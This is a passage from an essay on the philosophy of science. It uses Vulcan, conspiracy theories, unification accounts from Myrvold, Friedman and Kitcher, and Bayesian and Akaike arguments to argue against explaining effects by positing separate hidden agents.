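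Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. The prediction was less specific than the one for Neptune, because he could calculate the mass from Mercury's drift only by assuming a distance. A single planet about halfway between Mercury and the Sun would need roughly Mercury's mass. Le Verrier realized that people should already have noticed such a bright object during a total eclipse, so he thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

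Le Verrier changed his mind when Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, wrote to say that he had watched a small dot cross the face of the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him for an hour and went home convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit that observers could check. According to Thomas Levenson's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* (2015), the planet, soon known as Vulcan, would circle the Sun in just under 20 days, never appear more than eight degrees from it, and cross its face two to four times a year. But the object Lescarbault reported was too small to account for all of Mercury's drift.

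In 1860, observers in Australia and India watched the Sun when Vulcan should have crossed it, and saw nothing. The American astronomer Benjamin Gould photographed the eclipse of 1869, when a planet massive enough to disturb Mercury should have been about as bright as the North Star. He examined his own 42 plates and some of about 400 taken by others, and found no planet. Two astronomers reported strange stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave disagreed. By 1908, when Charles Perrine photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun and matched every one to a known star, few astronomers still expected to find Vulcan.

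Vulcan's defenders answered these failures in different ways. Some recalculated the orbit, which gave observers new dates to try. When Vulcan failed to appear in October 1876, Le Verrier calculated a more steeply tilted orbit and warned that the next crossing might be five years away or more. That was still a prediction, although a less risky one. Yvon Villarceau replied to Gould's photographs that some arrangements of asteroids could pull on Mercury and escape detection, but he gave observers no place to look for them. Yet he had not invented the asteroids to explain away the photographs. Le Verrier had preferred that explanation from the start, so it would sometimes be unfair to judge an addition only by when its defender brings it up.

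Other astronomers tried different repairs. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which removed Mercury's excess but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. His colleagues could test the change on the Moon, which he had not been trying to explain, because the law applies everywhere. Hugo von Seeliger suggested that there were clouds of fine particles around the Sun. This satisfied Newcomb, though Sheehan and Misch think it only hid the problem.

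In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without any hidden matter. The theory also implied that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.7 arcseconds, and British astronomers confirmed this at the eclipse of 1919.

Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan as hidden planets, for the same kind of reason. In Lakatos's terms, both proposals were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was empirically progressive. Le Verrier made no error of method in proposing Vulcan, but people later erred by defending the hidden matter in ways that gave observers nothing new to look for. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one.

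### Tests or reasons?

Philosophers often use Neptune to explain what "ad hoc" means. John Worrall describes the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc in the sense that Adams and Le Verrier introduced it to solve a problem, but as a potential advance because it added testable content. On a popular version of this view, a hypothesis is ad hoc as long as its only support is the evidence it was meant to explain. The Neptune hypothesis stopped being ad hoc in this sense when Galle observed the planet.

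Schindler objects that there is no sign astronomers thought Neptune ad hoc, even before Galle found it. In his account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from troublesome data is ad hoc if, apart from those data, neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's laws gave a good reason to expect another planet near Uranus. By the same reasoning, Vulcan wasn't ad hoc either, although it didn't exist.

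One of his examples shows why successful predictions may not be enough. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47. Ancient astronomers who followed Ptolemy had the planets moving on small circles whose centres travelled round the Earth. To keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun, they added a rule that the centres of their circles always lie on the line between the Earth and the Sun. This rule correctly predicts where Venus will be next year, but nothing else in Ptolemy's system explains why the centres should lie there. In Copernicus's system, both planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they cannot appear far from the Sun.

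Suppose a creationist says that God placed fossils in the rocks as a playful test of faith. If this covers all fossils, every new fossil supports it, yet it still looks ad hoc. Lakatos would not count a new fossil as progress for this theory, because geologists expect it too. He likewise denies that finding another white swan is progress for someone who says that all swans are white. Schindler admits some sympathy with the complaint that such support isn't independent enough.

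Schindler's more realistic case is the Higgs mechanism, by which particles acquire mass in the standard theory of particle physics. Physicists had called it ad hoc, partly because they had to put many masses in by hand to match experiments. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 gave the mechanism strong independent support but did not resolve those complaints. Lorentz's behaviour also fits Schindler's account. Lorentz tried to make the contraction of moving bodies plausible by supposing that the forces holding matter together act through the aether, as electrical forces do. In 1915 he told Einstein that the contraction would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this argument more.

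An ad hoc hypothesis can also be true. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift over the year, but nobody in Copernicus's time could detect this. Copernicus replied that the stars were far more distant than people thought. Schindler counts this as ad hoc because it clashed with the accepted astronomy of the day. But the stars are that far away, and astronomers measured the shift in 1838.

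Other philosophers define "ad hoc" differently or abandon the term. Jeroen Smid, in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2023), calls a solution ad hoc if no explanation supports it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. J. Christopher Hunt, in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012), concludes that scientists use the term to express their individual aesthetic sense. Schindler replies that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, people could patch every theory at will and would have no rational way to choose between theories.

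On Schindler's account, a believer who posits a new demon must back it with something already established. Someone with a rich enough demonology could claim to have done so, since the demonology might imply that every forest has its demon. Schindler blocks this by requiring the backing theory itself to have empirical support. That seems right, but it means a believer who avoids testing the new demon still has to produce evidence for the demonology.

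### Conspirators

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper criticised what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a war or a depression by discovering who wanted and planned it. He traced this view to Homer, whose gods plot the course of the Trojan War. He thought people had stopped believing in those gods and put powerful groups, such as bankers or monopolists, in their place.

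He granted that conspiracies happen, but held that they rarely turn out as planned, because actions have effects that nobody intends. A person who wants to buy a house in a village does not want house prices to rise, yet tends to raise them by becoming another buyer. Someone who asks who wanted higher prices may pick out the sellers, though the sellers did nothing to raise them.

The philosopher Charles Pigden replied in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995) that hardly anyone believes conspiracies explain everything, so we learn nothing about a particular plot by refuting that view. Many real conspiracies have occurred, and Pigden holds that we should judge each theory on its evidence. Philosophers now call this approach *particularism*.

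In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley objects that believers can maintain some conspiracy theories over time only by distrusting more and more people. He does not rest his case on unfalsifiability, because he accepts that conspiracy theorists may reasonably expect missing or misleading evidence, since conspirators, unlike the particles that physicists study, try to hide.

Suppose a resident of the street with the missing parcels decides that the courier is stealing them. The firm's records put the van across town at the time, so the resident concludes that the dispatcher altered them. A neighbour's camera shows a stranger taking a parcel, so the resident concludes that the neighbour faked the film. When the police arrest the stranger, the resident decides that they are part of the plot too. The resident has also undermined the original case, because the evidence that the parcels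 ever reached the street came from the website of the courier, whose records the resident now distrusts.

Keeley's argument is strongest where institutions are mostly independent and honest. At the Moscow trials of 1936 to 1938, Soviet police, prosecutors, judges and newspapers all helped to convict people of invented plots, and anyone who distrusted all of them was right. But critics of the trials also had evidence. One defendant confessed to a meeting in 1932 at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen, which had closed years earlier.

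Steve Clarke thought Keeley's approach inadequate and turned to Lakatos. In *Conspiracy Theories and Conspiracy Theorizing* (2002), he argues that conspiracy theorists tend to hold on to their theories after they have become the core of a degenerating research programme. He attributes this partly to a common tendency to explain events by people's characters and aims while underrating their circumstances. He concludes that some initial scepticism towards their theories is justified. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme, so Clarke's argument cannot show that a given theory is false.

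A growing list of conspirators is not in itself a fault in a theory. In the Watergate affair, the list grew from five burglars at the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972 to President Nixon and his closest aides. Reporters found that a $25,000 cheque meant for Nixon's campaign had gone into a burglar's bank account. A year later, before the public knew that Nixon recorded his conversations, Nixon's former lawyer, John Dean, accused him of joining the cover-up. The recordings then confirmed the accusation. Investigators added people because evidence led to them, whereas the resident adds the neighbour and the police only because their evidence clears the courier.

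In this respect the resident's conspirators resemble Faustus's demons. Each is added after a contrary fact appears, with exactly the powers needed to explain it away, and nothing else supports the addition. Unlike demons, though, the conspirators are people, and we know that people sometimes conspire. By Schindler's standard, this background knowledge gives at least some support to the general idea of a plot, though not to the guilt of this neighbour. We also know that people talk, have bank accounts, and cannot be in two places at once.

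Each added conspirator gives investigators something new to check. Suppose every member of a plot has an independent 1% chance each year of giving it away. Three people would have a 97% chance of keeping the secret for a year, but 300 people would have only about a 5% chance. Adding demons carries no such risk, because nobody knows how often demons reveal secrets. The resident can avoid this risk only by claiming that these particular conspirators never confess, leave no records and can corrupt any witness, but such conspirators would have very little in common with the people we know to be capable of conspiracy.

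## Why separate agents teach nothing about the next case

Premise 2 is that if each effect has its own hidden agent, studying one effect teaches us nothing about the next. Police can use what they learn from one plot to investigate another, because all conspirators are people, but a spirit posited to explain one effect offers no such help with other effects.

Premise 2 describes a fault that remains even when premise 1 no longer applies. If a spirit is said to bring fever in exactly one year in ten, good records could refute the claim that it exists, but the fever pattern has no bearing on the harvest.

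### Two spirits or one flood

In an imaginary valley, fever and crop failure each occur one year in ten. Some villagers blame a fever spirit and a harvest spirit that act independently. Others blame the river, whose floods spread fever and rot the crops.

On the flood hypothesis, the river floods in one year in ten. Each disaster has a probability of 0.91 in a flood year and 0.01 in any other year. The overall probability of fever is therefore 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, and a failed harvest has the same probability. The two groups of villagers agree on how probable each disaster is, so a record of fevers alone cannot favour either group's hypothesis.

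The two groups of villagers disagree about how likely the harvest is to fail once fever has broken out. Believers in the two spirits still put the probability at 0.1. Believers in floods expect the river to flood in 100 of 1,000 typical years, and fever to follow in 91 of those. They expect another 9 fevers in the 900 years without a flood, which makes 100 fever years in all. The harvest fails in about 83 of the 91 fever years with a flood, and in almost none of the other 9, so seeing fever raises their probability of a failed harvest from 0.1 to about 0.83. They would be wise to buy grain as soon as people fall ill, whereas the believers in spirits have no reason to.

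Suppose fever and a failed harvest come in the same year. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if two independent spirits cause them, and about 0.083 if floods cause both. One such year therefore favours the flood explanation by a Bayes factor of about 8.3.

The evidence could also have counted against the flood hypothesis. A year with fever and a good harvest has a probability of 0.09 on the spirit hypothesis and 0.017 on the flood hypothesis, so it favours the spirit hypothesis by about 5 to 1. Sometimes separate causes are the right answer. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant, which are the same colour for unrelated reasons. Premise 2 is compatible with this. If the valley's disasters are unconnected, nobody can use one to predict the other, so believing in separate spirits doesn't make anyone's predictions worse.

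The calculation also depends on separate spirits being independent, but they might be alike or act together. If they are alike, a villager who discovers that the fever spirit sleeps in winter has learned something about the harvest spirit too. Premise 2 is strictly true only of agents with no known likeness or connection, so it applies only partly to believers who organise their gods into a family with common customs. It still applies to someone who invents a new being for each puzzle, because all that this person claims to know about each being is the puzzle it solves.

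### Myrvold's measure, and spirits with a pact

The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold treats this kind of connection as the main virtue of a unified theory. According to Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), a theory unifies two phenomena if it makes them informative about each other when they would otherwise seem independent. We can measure this by comparing how often the theory leads us to expect both phenomena together with how often they would coincide by chance:

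r = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio r is 1 for the independent spirits and 8.3 for the flood. Myrvold takes the logarithm of r to express it as an amount of information. In base 2, this gives 0 bits for the spirits and about 3 bits for the flood.

The ratio also shows where the evidence for the flood comes from. Writing K for the Bayes factor of the flood against the spirits,

K(A and B) = K(A) × K(B) × (r on the flood hypothesis / r on the spirit hypothesis)

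Fever alone has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does a failed harvest alone, so K(A) and K(B) are both 1. All the support for the flood hypothesis therefore comes from the connection it makes between the two disasters.

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's account makes support too easy to get. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, describes his objection that somebody could gain support on this account by combining two unrelated theories.

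The valley is a simple case of the same kind. A villager who has studied the records says the two spirits have a pact. In every 10,000 years they act together in 829, the fever spirit acts alone in 171, the harvest spirit acts alone in 171, and both rest in the remainder. These figures give every combination of disasters exactly the probability it has on the flood hypothesis. The villager seems to have explained nothing, even though under the pact fever raises the probability of a failed harvest to 0.83, and a year with both disasters favours the pact over independent spirits by the same 8 to 1.

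Myrvold accepts this kind of result. In *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2016), he distinguishes the kind of unification he had measured earlier from the kind in which a hypothesis traces several phenomena to a common origin. He argues that only mutual information adds to the support a hypothesis gets from the evidence, and that a common origin is at best a rule of thumb, of limited use, for judging that support. The flood does well on his account because a common cause makes its effects informative about each other. According to Castellani and colleagues, he replies to Lange that support for a stapled theory looks wrong only to someone who has already assumed that the support must come from explaining something.

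Myrvold seems to be right about prediction. A villager who believes in the pact will also buy grain at the first sign of fever, and will do just as well as one who believes in the flood. If we still prefer the flood explanation, one option Castellani and colleagues discuss is to give a higher prior probability to a hypothesis with a genuine common origin.

The two hypotheses differ in whether they predict a third effect. People know from other rivers that floods wash away bridges and leave mud in cellars, so a villager who believes in floods can expect the same here and check the cellars. The pact covers only fever and harvests. To include bridges, a villager would have to add a bridge spirit, and could not set its terms until somebody had compared the record of broken bridges with the records of fever and harvests. The pact therefore lets villagers infer one effect from another only if people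 have already found that the two go together.

### From fifty-five movers to one law

Aristotle's astronomy contains an unusually orderly set of separate movers. Greek astronomers had explained the wandering paths of the planets by supposing that each planet rides on several nested spheres, which turn steadily about different axes. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle added spheres to stop each planet's motion from disturbing the next planet down. He counted 55 spheres, or 47 without certain motions of the Sun and Moon, although commentators have noticed that the subtraction seems to give 49. He held that each of these eternal motions needs its own eternal mover, which causes motion by being an object of desire. Medieval philosophers identified the movers with intelligences, beings rather like angels.

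Aristotle's unmoved movers are all eternal and unchanging, so a believer can infer that every sphere will keep turning at a steady rate. But nothing about Saturn's movers helps anyone work out how long Jupiter takes to go round. Astronomers had to find the axis and speed of each sphere by watching the planet it carried. Their predictions depended only on how the spheres turned, and would have been the same whatever preferences the movers had.

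In fourteenth-century Paris, Jean Buridan proposed that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it an *impetus*, which increases with the stone's speed and the amount of matter in it. Air resistance and the stone's weight gradually use up the impetus. Buridan suggested that God might have given each heavenly sphere an impetus at the creation, which would last forever because nothing resisted it. No intelligence would then be needed to keep the sphere moving. He offered this tentatively and left the decision to the theologians, and many writers continued to believe in the intelligences for another three centuries.

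Buridan gained a good deal by replacing the spheres' many agents with one kind of cause, impetus, because grindstones and javelins were now relevant to the heavens. But each sphere still needed its own amount of impetus, and he could find that amount only by observing how fast the sphere turned. He still had not connected the speed of one sphere to that of another.

As a young man, Johannes Kepler thought that a soul moved the planets. He later noted that the moving cause grows weaker with distance from the Sun, as light does, and wrote in 1621 that the word "soul" should be replaced with "force". By then he had also found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9, Earth years, which matches observation.

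Isaac Newton then derived Kepler's rule from a single law of gravity, which also applies to falling stones. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as a stone at the surface, so gravity should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. A stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. In one second, the Moon should therefore fall about 1.4 millimetres from the straight line it would otherwise follow, and the size and period of its orbit give the same figure. Someone who explained the Moon's motion by an intelligence, and a stone's fall by a natural tendency to move downwards, would have had no reason to make this comparison.

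Castellani and colleagues quote the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's remark that Newton's law of gravitation explained all three of Kepler's laws, though "no connexion of these laws had been visible before". Astronomers gained a great deal once they could apply what they learned from a falling stone to the Moon. This history does not show that belief in agents prevents such discoveries, since Newton himself thought that God had arranged the planets in their orbits.

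### How friction stopped being only a name

Rogers admitted that his sceptic's "friction" was only a name for a list of properties. The law F = μN predicts how friction changes with load for a given pair of surfaces, but knowing μ for wood on wood doesn't help predict μ for steel on steel. In this respect, physicists were little better off than if each pair of materials had its own demon.

From the 1930s Philip Bowden and David Tabor, working mainly in Cambridge, connected friction with other properties of solids. Even polished metal is rough on a small scale, so two blocks touch only where their highest points meet. Those points squash until the area of real contact, A, is large enough to carry the load. If the softer metal yields at a pressure H, its hardness, then A = N/H. Where the points touch, the metals stick together, and sliding has to shear these junctions. If it takes a force s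 to shear each unit of area, then

F = sA = (s/H) × N

so μ is simply s/H. The law that Faustus matched by having demons rush out of pores now follows from how metals deform. If a block presses on fairly soft steel with 20 newtons, and the steel yields at 2 billion newtons per square metre, the real contact is only a hundredth of a square millimetre. This remains true whether the block lies flat or stands on end, which explains why the drag is the same either way.

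Engineers can find the hardness H by pressing a hard ball into the metal and measuring the dent, and the shear strength s by shearing a sample. Bowden and Tabor estimated the real area of contact by passing an electric current between the blocks, since current flows easily only where metal touches metal. Nobody could make such independent checks on demons. The theory also implies that a thin film of soft metal on hard steel should reduce friction, because the film shears easily while the steel beneath keeps the area of contact small, and experiments confirmed that it does.

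The simple formula predicts a μ of about 0.2 for most metals, but the measured value in air is often above 0.5. Tabor later explained much of the difference by showing that the junctions grow as the blocks begin to slide. He added this to explain a result that didn't fit, but it concerned the shape of real junctions, and people could look for their growth in other experiments.

Friction also produces heat, and James Joule showed in the 1840s that a given amount of work produces the same amount of heat whichever materials rub together. Dragging Rogers's brick one metre against a force of 8 newtons takes 8 joules of work, and almost all of it becomes heat, enough to warm a gram of water by nearly two degrees Celsius. Faustus could reply that crushed demons give off heat, but he could not work out how much without using Joule's result.

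### Friedman on facts we have to accept

These cases suggest that separate agents are poor explanations as well as poor guides to the future. The philosopher Michael Friedman proposed a reason in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), arguing that scientists help us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation.

His main example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept as unrelated facts how the pressure of a gas varies with volume and temperature, how fast it diffuses, and how much heat it takes to warm it. If gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, all three facts follow from those laws, which also cover planets and falling bodies.

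Counting facts is difficult because anyone can turn two laws into one sentence by writing "and" between them, and a logician can split any single law into any number of sentences. Friedman therefore counted only facts that are *independently acceptable*, which roughly means that there could be enough evidence to accept one without enough to accept the other. Experiments on gases may justify accepting a gas law while leaving a law of falling bodies in doubt, so the two laws still count as two when somebody joins them with "and".

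Under the same rule, a believer can't claim that "the spirits did it" unifies the valley's disasters. The villagers' evidence for the fever spirit is the fever, which gives them no reason to believe in a harvest spirit. Attributing the two disasters to the decisions of separate spirits also leaves those decisions unexplained.

In 1976 Philip Kitcher raised what many philosophers took to be a fatal objection to Friedman's theory. On Friedman's exact definition, a law can explain others only if it cannot itself be split into independently acceptable parts, yet scientists often explain things by combining several laws. Roche and Sober think a modified definition avoids the objection, but they have other doubts about the theory. They also warn against confusing the claim that explaining something is the same as unifying it with the claim that a unifying hypothesis is often more credible or predicts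 better. The second claim may be true even if the first is false. Premise 2 needs only the claim about prediction, so it does not depend on Friedman's theory.

### Kitcher on few patterns and strict ones

Kitcher developed a rival account, in which what matters is the number of *argument patterns*. He introduced it in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and revised it in 1989. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a statement of which lines follow from which. In one of his examples, from biology, two groups of organisms have a common ancestor, the ancestor had a certain trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing altered it along either line of descent, so both groups have the trait. Biologists can fill the blanks with bats, humans and the bones of the forelimb, or with many other groups and traits.

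Kitcher argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that the best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. He also requires the patterns to be *stringent*, meaning that it is hard for an argument to fit them. Without this condition, unification would be trivial, because the single pattern "α, therefore α", in which any statement can replace α, would yield every accepted fact.

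Believers in separate agents face a dilemma. If all their explanations have the form "some spirit wanted α, whatever that spirit wants happens, therefore α", they need only one pattern, but it fits anything. If they give each spirit particular habits, so that the fever spirit can bring only fevers, the patterns are stricter, but each effect needs its own. The theory of gravity avoids both problems because one strict pattern covers the Moon, the tides and a dropped stone.

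Kitcher tried to exclude trivial patterns with a further test. Suppose we relax the instructions so that any expression of the right grammatical type can fill a blank. If we can then derive any sentence, the unification is spurious. The catch-all spirit fails this test, since α could be any sentence.

Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that the test is both too strict and too lenient. It excludes some ordinary reasoning, such as explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. It also accepts "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because this pattern can yield only sentences about things bigger than the moon. A believer could exploit this leniency by positing one spirit for fevers and another for harvests, each with a pattern that yields only sentences about its own subject.

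Gijsbers finds Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert's account of unification more promising. They treat a body of knowledge as more unified when more of its data follow from a small set of basic assumptions. They set the weights so that each new basic hypothesis reduces unity by more than a single newly derived observation increases it. A spirit that explains one fever therefore leaves our knowledge less unified than before, while a law that covers many fevers can leave it more unified. This seems to capture premise 2 better than Kitcher's test, though Schurz and Lambert partly build the result into their choice of weights.

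### One agent behind everything

A believer might try to escape premise 2 by replacing all the separate agents with one. The fever and the failed harvest would then have the same cause.

Even a single agent behind every phenomenon doesn't by itself help predict the next case. If a god decides about fevers and harvests separately, for unknown reasons, a fever gives the villagers no reason to change what they expect of the harvest. Like the parcel thief, an all-purpose agent is useful for prediction only if its habits are known, and the easiest way to give it habits is to copy the regularities that science has found.

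Jeffrey Roland shows that this move causes serious trouble for Kitcher. People had worried that someone who valued unity too highly would impose it on a world that lacks it. Kitcher replied that scientists would recognise that no single pattern gives true arguments covering every case. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, answers with a recipe for converting any science into theology. Applied to the biological pattern, it gives the following argument:

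1. God willed that the two groups have a common ancestor.
2. God willed that the ancestor have the trait.
3. God willed that the trait be heritable.
4. God willed that nothing alter the trait along either line of descent.
5. Whatever God wills happens.

*Conclusion:* both groups have the trait.

Roland calls a science "redeemed" once every pattern in it has undergone this treatment. The redeemed science explains the same facts as the original with the same number of patterns. Its patterns are also equally strict, because an argument can fit a redeemed pattern only if the original argument fits the ordinary pattern. The redeemed science is thus much harder to dismiss than the catch-all spirit. It may even appear more unified than the original, since all its patterns now share a form. Kitcher therefore needs a reason to prefer ordinary biology, and Roland calls this the God problem.

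One reply is that God is unnecessary here, because biologists get the same predictions without mentioning God. Kitcher had used a similar idea to defend the success of past science, arguing that only the working parts of a theory deserve belief. But he identified the working parts by their appearance in the successful patterns, and God appears in every redeemed premise. Consulting the ordinary patterns instead assumes the preference for ordinary science that the reply was supposed to justify. Roland finds the same circularity in the appeal to parsimony, since on Kitcher's account the most unifying patterns determine what kinds of thing we should believe in.

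Kitcher also said in 1981 that patterns unify better when they share a core, a smaller pattern that each contains. The words "God willed that" are more like a prefix added to a pattern than a core within it. Roland replies that if two ordinary patterns share a core, their redeemed versions share the redeemed version of that core, so ordinary science gains no advantage.

Someone might object that a god's will is arbitrary and would make nature chaotic. Roland suggests that the believer can answer that experience has been orderly so far, which is some reason to expect it to continue, and that a benevolent god would want people to live in a stable world. The first answer is fair, but it relies on observation, not the god, for all the regularity the believer needs. The second gives a reason to expect some kind of order, but not a particular law, such as gravity weakening with the square of the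 distance.

Roland's own solution is *causal realism*, the view that the world has a causal order that does not depend on which patterns scientists find most unifying. A causal realist can ask what produces the trait and, on that basis, conclude that God plays no part in producing it. Kitcher had avoided this view because he thought nobody had adequately explained how we could know about such an order, and Roland admits that he has not proved it. Causal realism also doesn't settle whether God plays a part, because a believer could accept it and say that God's will is the real cause of everything. The two sides would then disagree about what causes the trait, and settling that would take evidence.

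Kitcher's own work contains a simpler reply, which Roland does not discuss. Philosophers have long used the example of a magician who "hexes" some salt, which then dissolves in water. The spell is irrelevant, since salt dissolves without it. Kitcher considers a harder version, in which someone explains why salt dissolves by saying that it is *hexable*, meaning that a magician could cast a spell on it. Everything is hexable, so one could add this premise to every explanation in chemistry and still explain just as much. Kitcher answers that we should simplify derivations by dropping the clauses they don't need.

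We can treat the redeemed biology the same way. As Roland constructs it, its supporters accept the same statements about nature as ordinary biologists, including the statement that the trait is heritable. They can therefore start from that statement and reach the conclusion with one fewer premise. Both derivations are open to them, so they can compare the two without first deciding whether God is a working part of the theory.

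Friedman's way of counting suggests that the longer derivation goes no deeper, although a believer could object that it explains why the trait is heritable. The believer replaces each of the four facts that biologists had to accept with a decision by God to make it so, and adds the general claim that whatever God wills happens, which makes five unexplained premises instead of four. The result would be different if the believer could derive several of these decisions from a single divine aim that we had independent reason to accept, but the recipe supplies no such aim.

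Redeemed biology and ordinary biology score equally on Myrvold's measure. They assign the same probabilities, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 whatever anyone observes. Castellani and colleagues argue that finding a unified theory supports it only if scientists had good reason to doubt that any such theory would fit the data. They also use this argument to deny that conspiracy theories gain credit merely by tracing many events to one source. Newton could easily have failed to find one law for stones and planets, and he would have failed if the Moon had fallen 3 millimetres in a second instead of 1.4. Roland's recipe cannot fail in this way, since anyone can put "God willed that" in front of whatever scientists discover.

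## What each added agent costs in probability and complexity

Ordinary biology predicts the same things as a version that adds the premise that God wills every fact, so anyone who prefers ordinary biology has to count that premise against the other version. This appeals to *parsimony*, the principle that, other things equal, we should choose the theory that posits fewer things or fewer kinds of thing. According to Premise 3, which applies parsimony to hidden agents, each agent adds assumptions that need support.

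The best-known version of parsimony is Occam's razor, the rule that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar, though it is unclear how much of the rule is his. In a 2016 notebook entry called *Occam's Razor*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi grants that nearly everybody prefers simple theories, but finds it much less clear that this preference has any merit. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that adding an agent makes a theory worse in a way that matters, such as by making it less probable or its predictions less accurate.

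### Multiplying small probabilities

Every added claim is one more thing that could be false. Jansson and Tallant, in *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better*, base their defence of parsimony on the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than any of its parts. For example, the claim that a fever spirit and a harvest spirit both exist cannot be more probable than the claim that the fever spirit exists.

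If the agents are independent, the probability that they all exist falls quickly as more are added. Suppose we generously assign a prior probability of 1/10 to each spirit existing and causing its effect. Two spirits then have a joint prior of 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and n spirits have a joint prior of 1/10ⁿ. Now suppose a single cause would explain all the effects just as well, but has a prior of only 1/1,000.

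| Effects to explain | Prior of separate spirits | Prior of single cause | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 100 to 1 for the spirit |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 10 to 1 for the spirits |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | even |
| 4 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 to 1 for the single cause |
| 5 | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 to 1 for the single cause |

For one effect, the spirit is a hundred times more probable than the single cause, so this argument gives no reason to reject hidden agents in general. The two explanations are equally probable at three effects, and the single cause is more probable from four onward. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Each added spirit divides the prior of the spirit explanation by ten and does not change the prior of the single cause, so even a single cause with a prior of one in a million would be more probable from the seventh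 effect onward.

The calculation assumes that both explanations fit the effects equally well. Suppose instead that the spirits make each effect certain, while the single cause gives each one only an even chance. The single cause then becomes the more probable explanation only once there are five effects. If it gave each effect a probability of 1/10 or less, it would remain less probable however many effects there were.

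The calculation also assumes that the spirits are independent, but people who already believe in one spirit may find a second easier to accept. If the first spirit has a prior probability of 1/10 and each later one has a probability of 1/2 given those before it, the single cause becomes the more probable explanation only when there are at least eight effects. If the existence of one spirit made all the others certain, adding them would not lower the explanation's probability.

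The prior of the single cause must also stay constant as the list of effects grows. This is reasonable for a flood, because people know what floods do, but not for a god who decides about each effect separately. If such a god has a prior of 1/1,000 and a 1/10 chance of wanting any particular effect, the prior of a god who wants all n effects is 1/1,000 × 1/10ⁿ. This falls as fast as the prior of the separate spirits and always stays lower.

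Jansson and Tallant argue that a theory with more entities often fits the evidence as well as one with fewer only because someone has added an assumption to it. Two unseen planets could have disturbed Uranus just as Neptune does, but most pairs of planets would pull on Uranus in ways that no single planet could. If the two-planet theory leaves the planets' masses and orbits open, it makes the observed motion less probable than the one-planet theory does. If it requires masses and orbits that together reproduce the pull of one planet, it fits as well as the one-planet theory but has a lower prior probability. A defender of the panda-maker faced the same choice between leaving the god's aim open and naming the one aim that fits.

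This argument compares one planet with exactly two, or with exactly three. Jansson and Tallant accept that it does not generally favour one planet over the claim that there is more than one, which is true if any larger number is right. Similarly, the villagers might have good reason to reject a particular list of seven spirits without showing that no spirits are at work.

### One demon per measurement

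Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity differently in *How to Tell When Simpler … Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994), asking which theory will best predict new data rather than which is most probably true. Measurements contain random errors, and a theory with many adjustable parts can fit those errors as well as the underlying regularity, which statisticians call *overfitting*. New data will contain different errors, so an overfitted theory fits the new data less well than the old.

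Suppose a physicist drags Rogers's brick across a table under ten different loads and measures the drag each time. The law F = μN has one *adjustable parameter*, μ, a number that the physicist sets to fit the data. A believer says that a different demon, with its own strength, resists the brick on each trip. This gives ten adjustable parameters, so the believer can fit all ten measurements perfectly by setting each demon's strength to the drag on its trip.

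Forster and Sober use a result by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who found a way to estimate how well a fitted theory will predict new data of the same kind:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data already collected under the theory, with the theory's parameters set to fit those data as well as possible. Under certain conditions, the score on average equals the fitted theory's log-likelihood on new data.

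The brick example shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the law is true and the errors follow the usual bell curve, with a known typical size. The log-likelihood is then a constant, C, minus half the sum of the squared misses, with each miss measured in units of the typical error. The demons fit every measurement exactly, so their log-likelihood is C. If the physicist knew the true μ, the squared misses would add up to about 10, one for each measurement. Choosing the μ that best fits the data reduces the sum to about 9, so the law's log-likelihood is about C − 4.5.

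The physicist repeats the ten trips. The believer predicts that each demon will push as hard as before, so each prediction contains the old measurement error, and each new measurement contains a new one. The believer's squared misses now add up to about 20. The law's squared misses add up to about 11, because the old errors slightly distorted the estimate of μ.

| | Log-likelihood on the first ten trips | Adjustable parameters | Akaike score | Average log-likelihood on ten repeat trips |
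|---|---|---|---|---|
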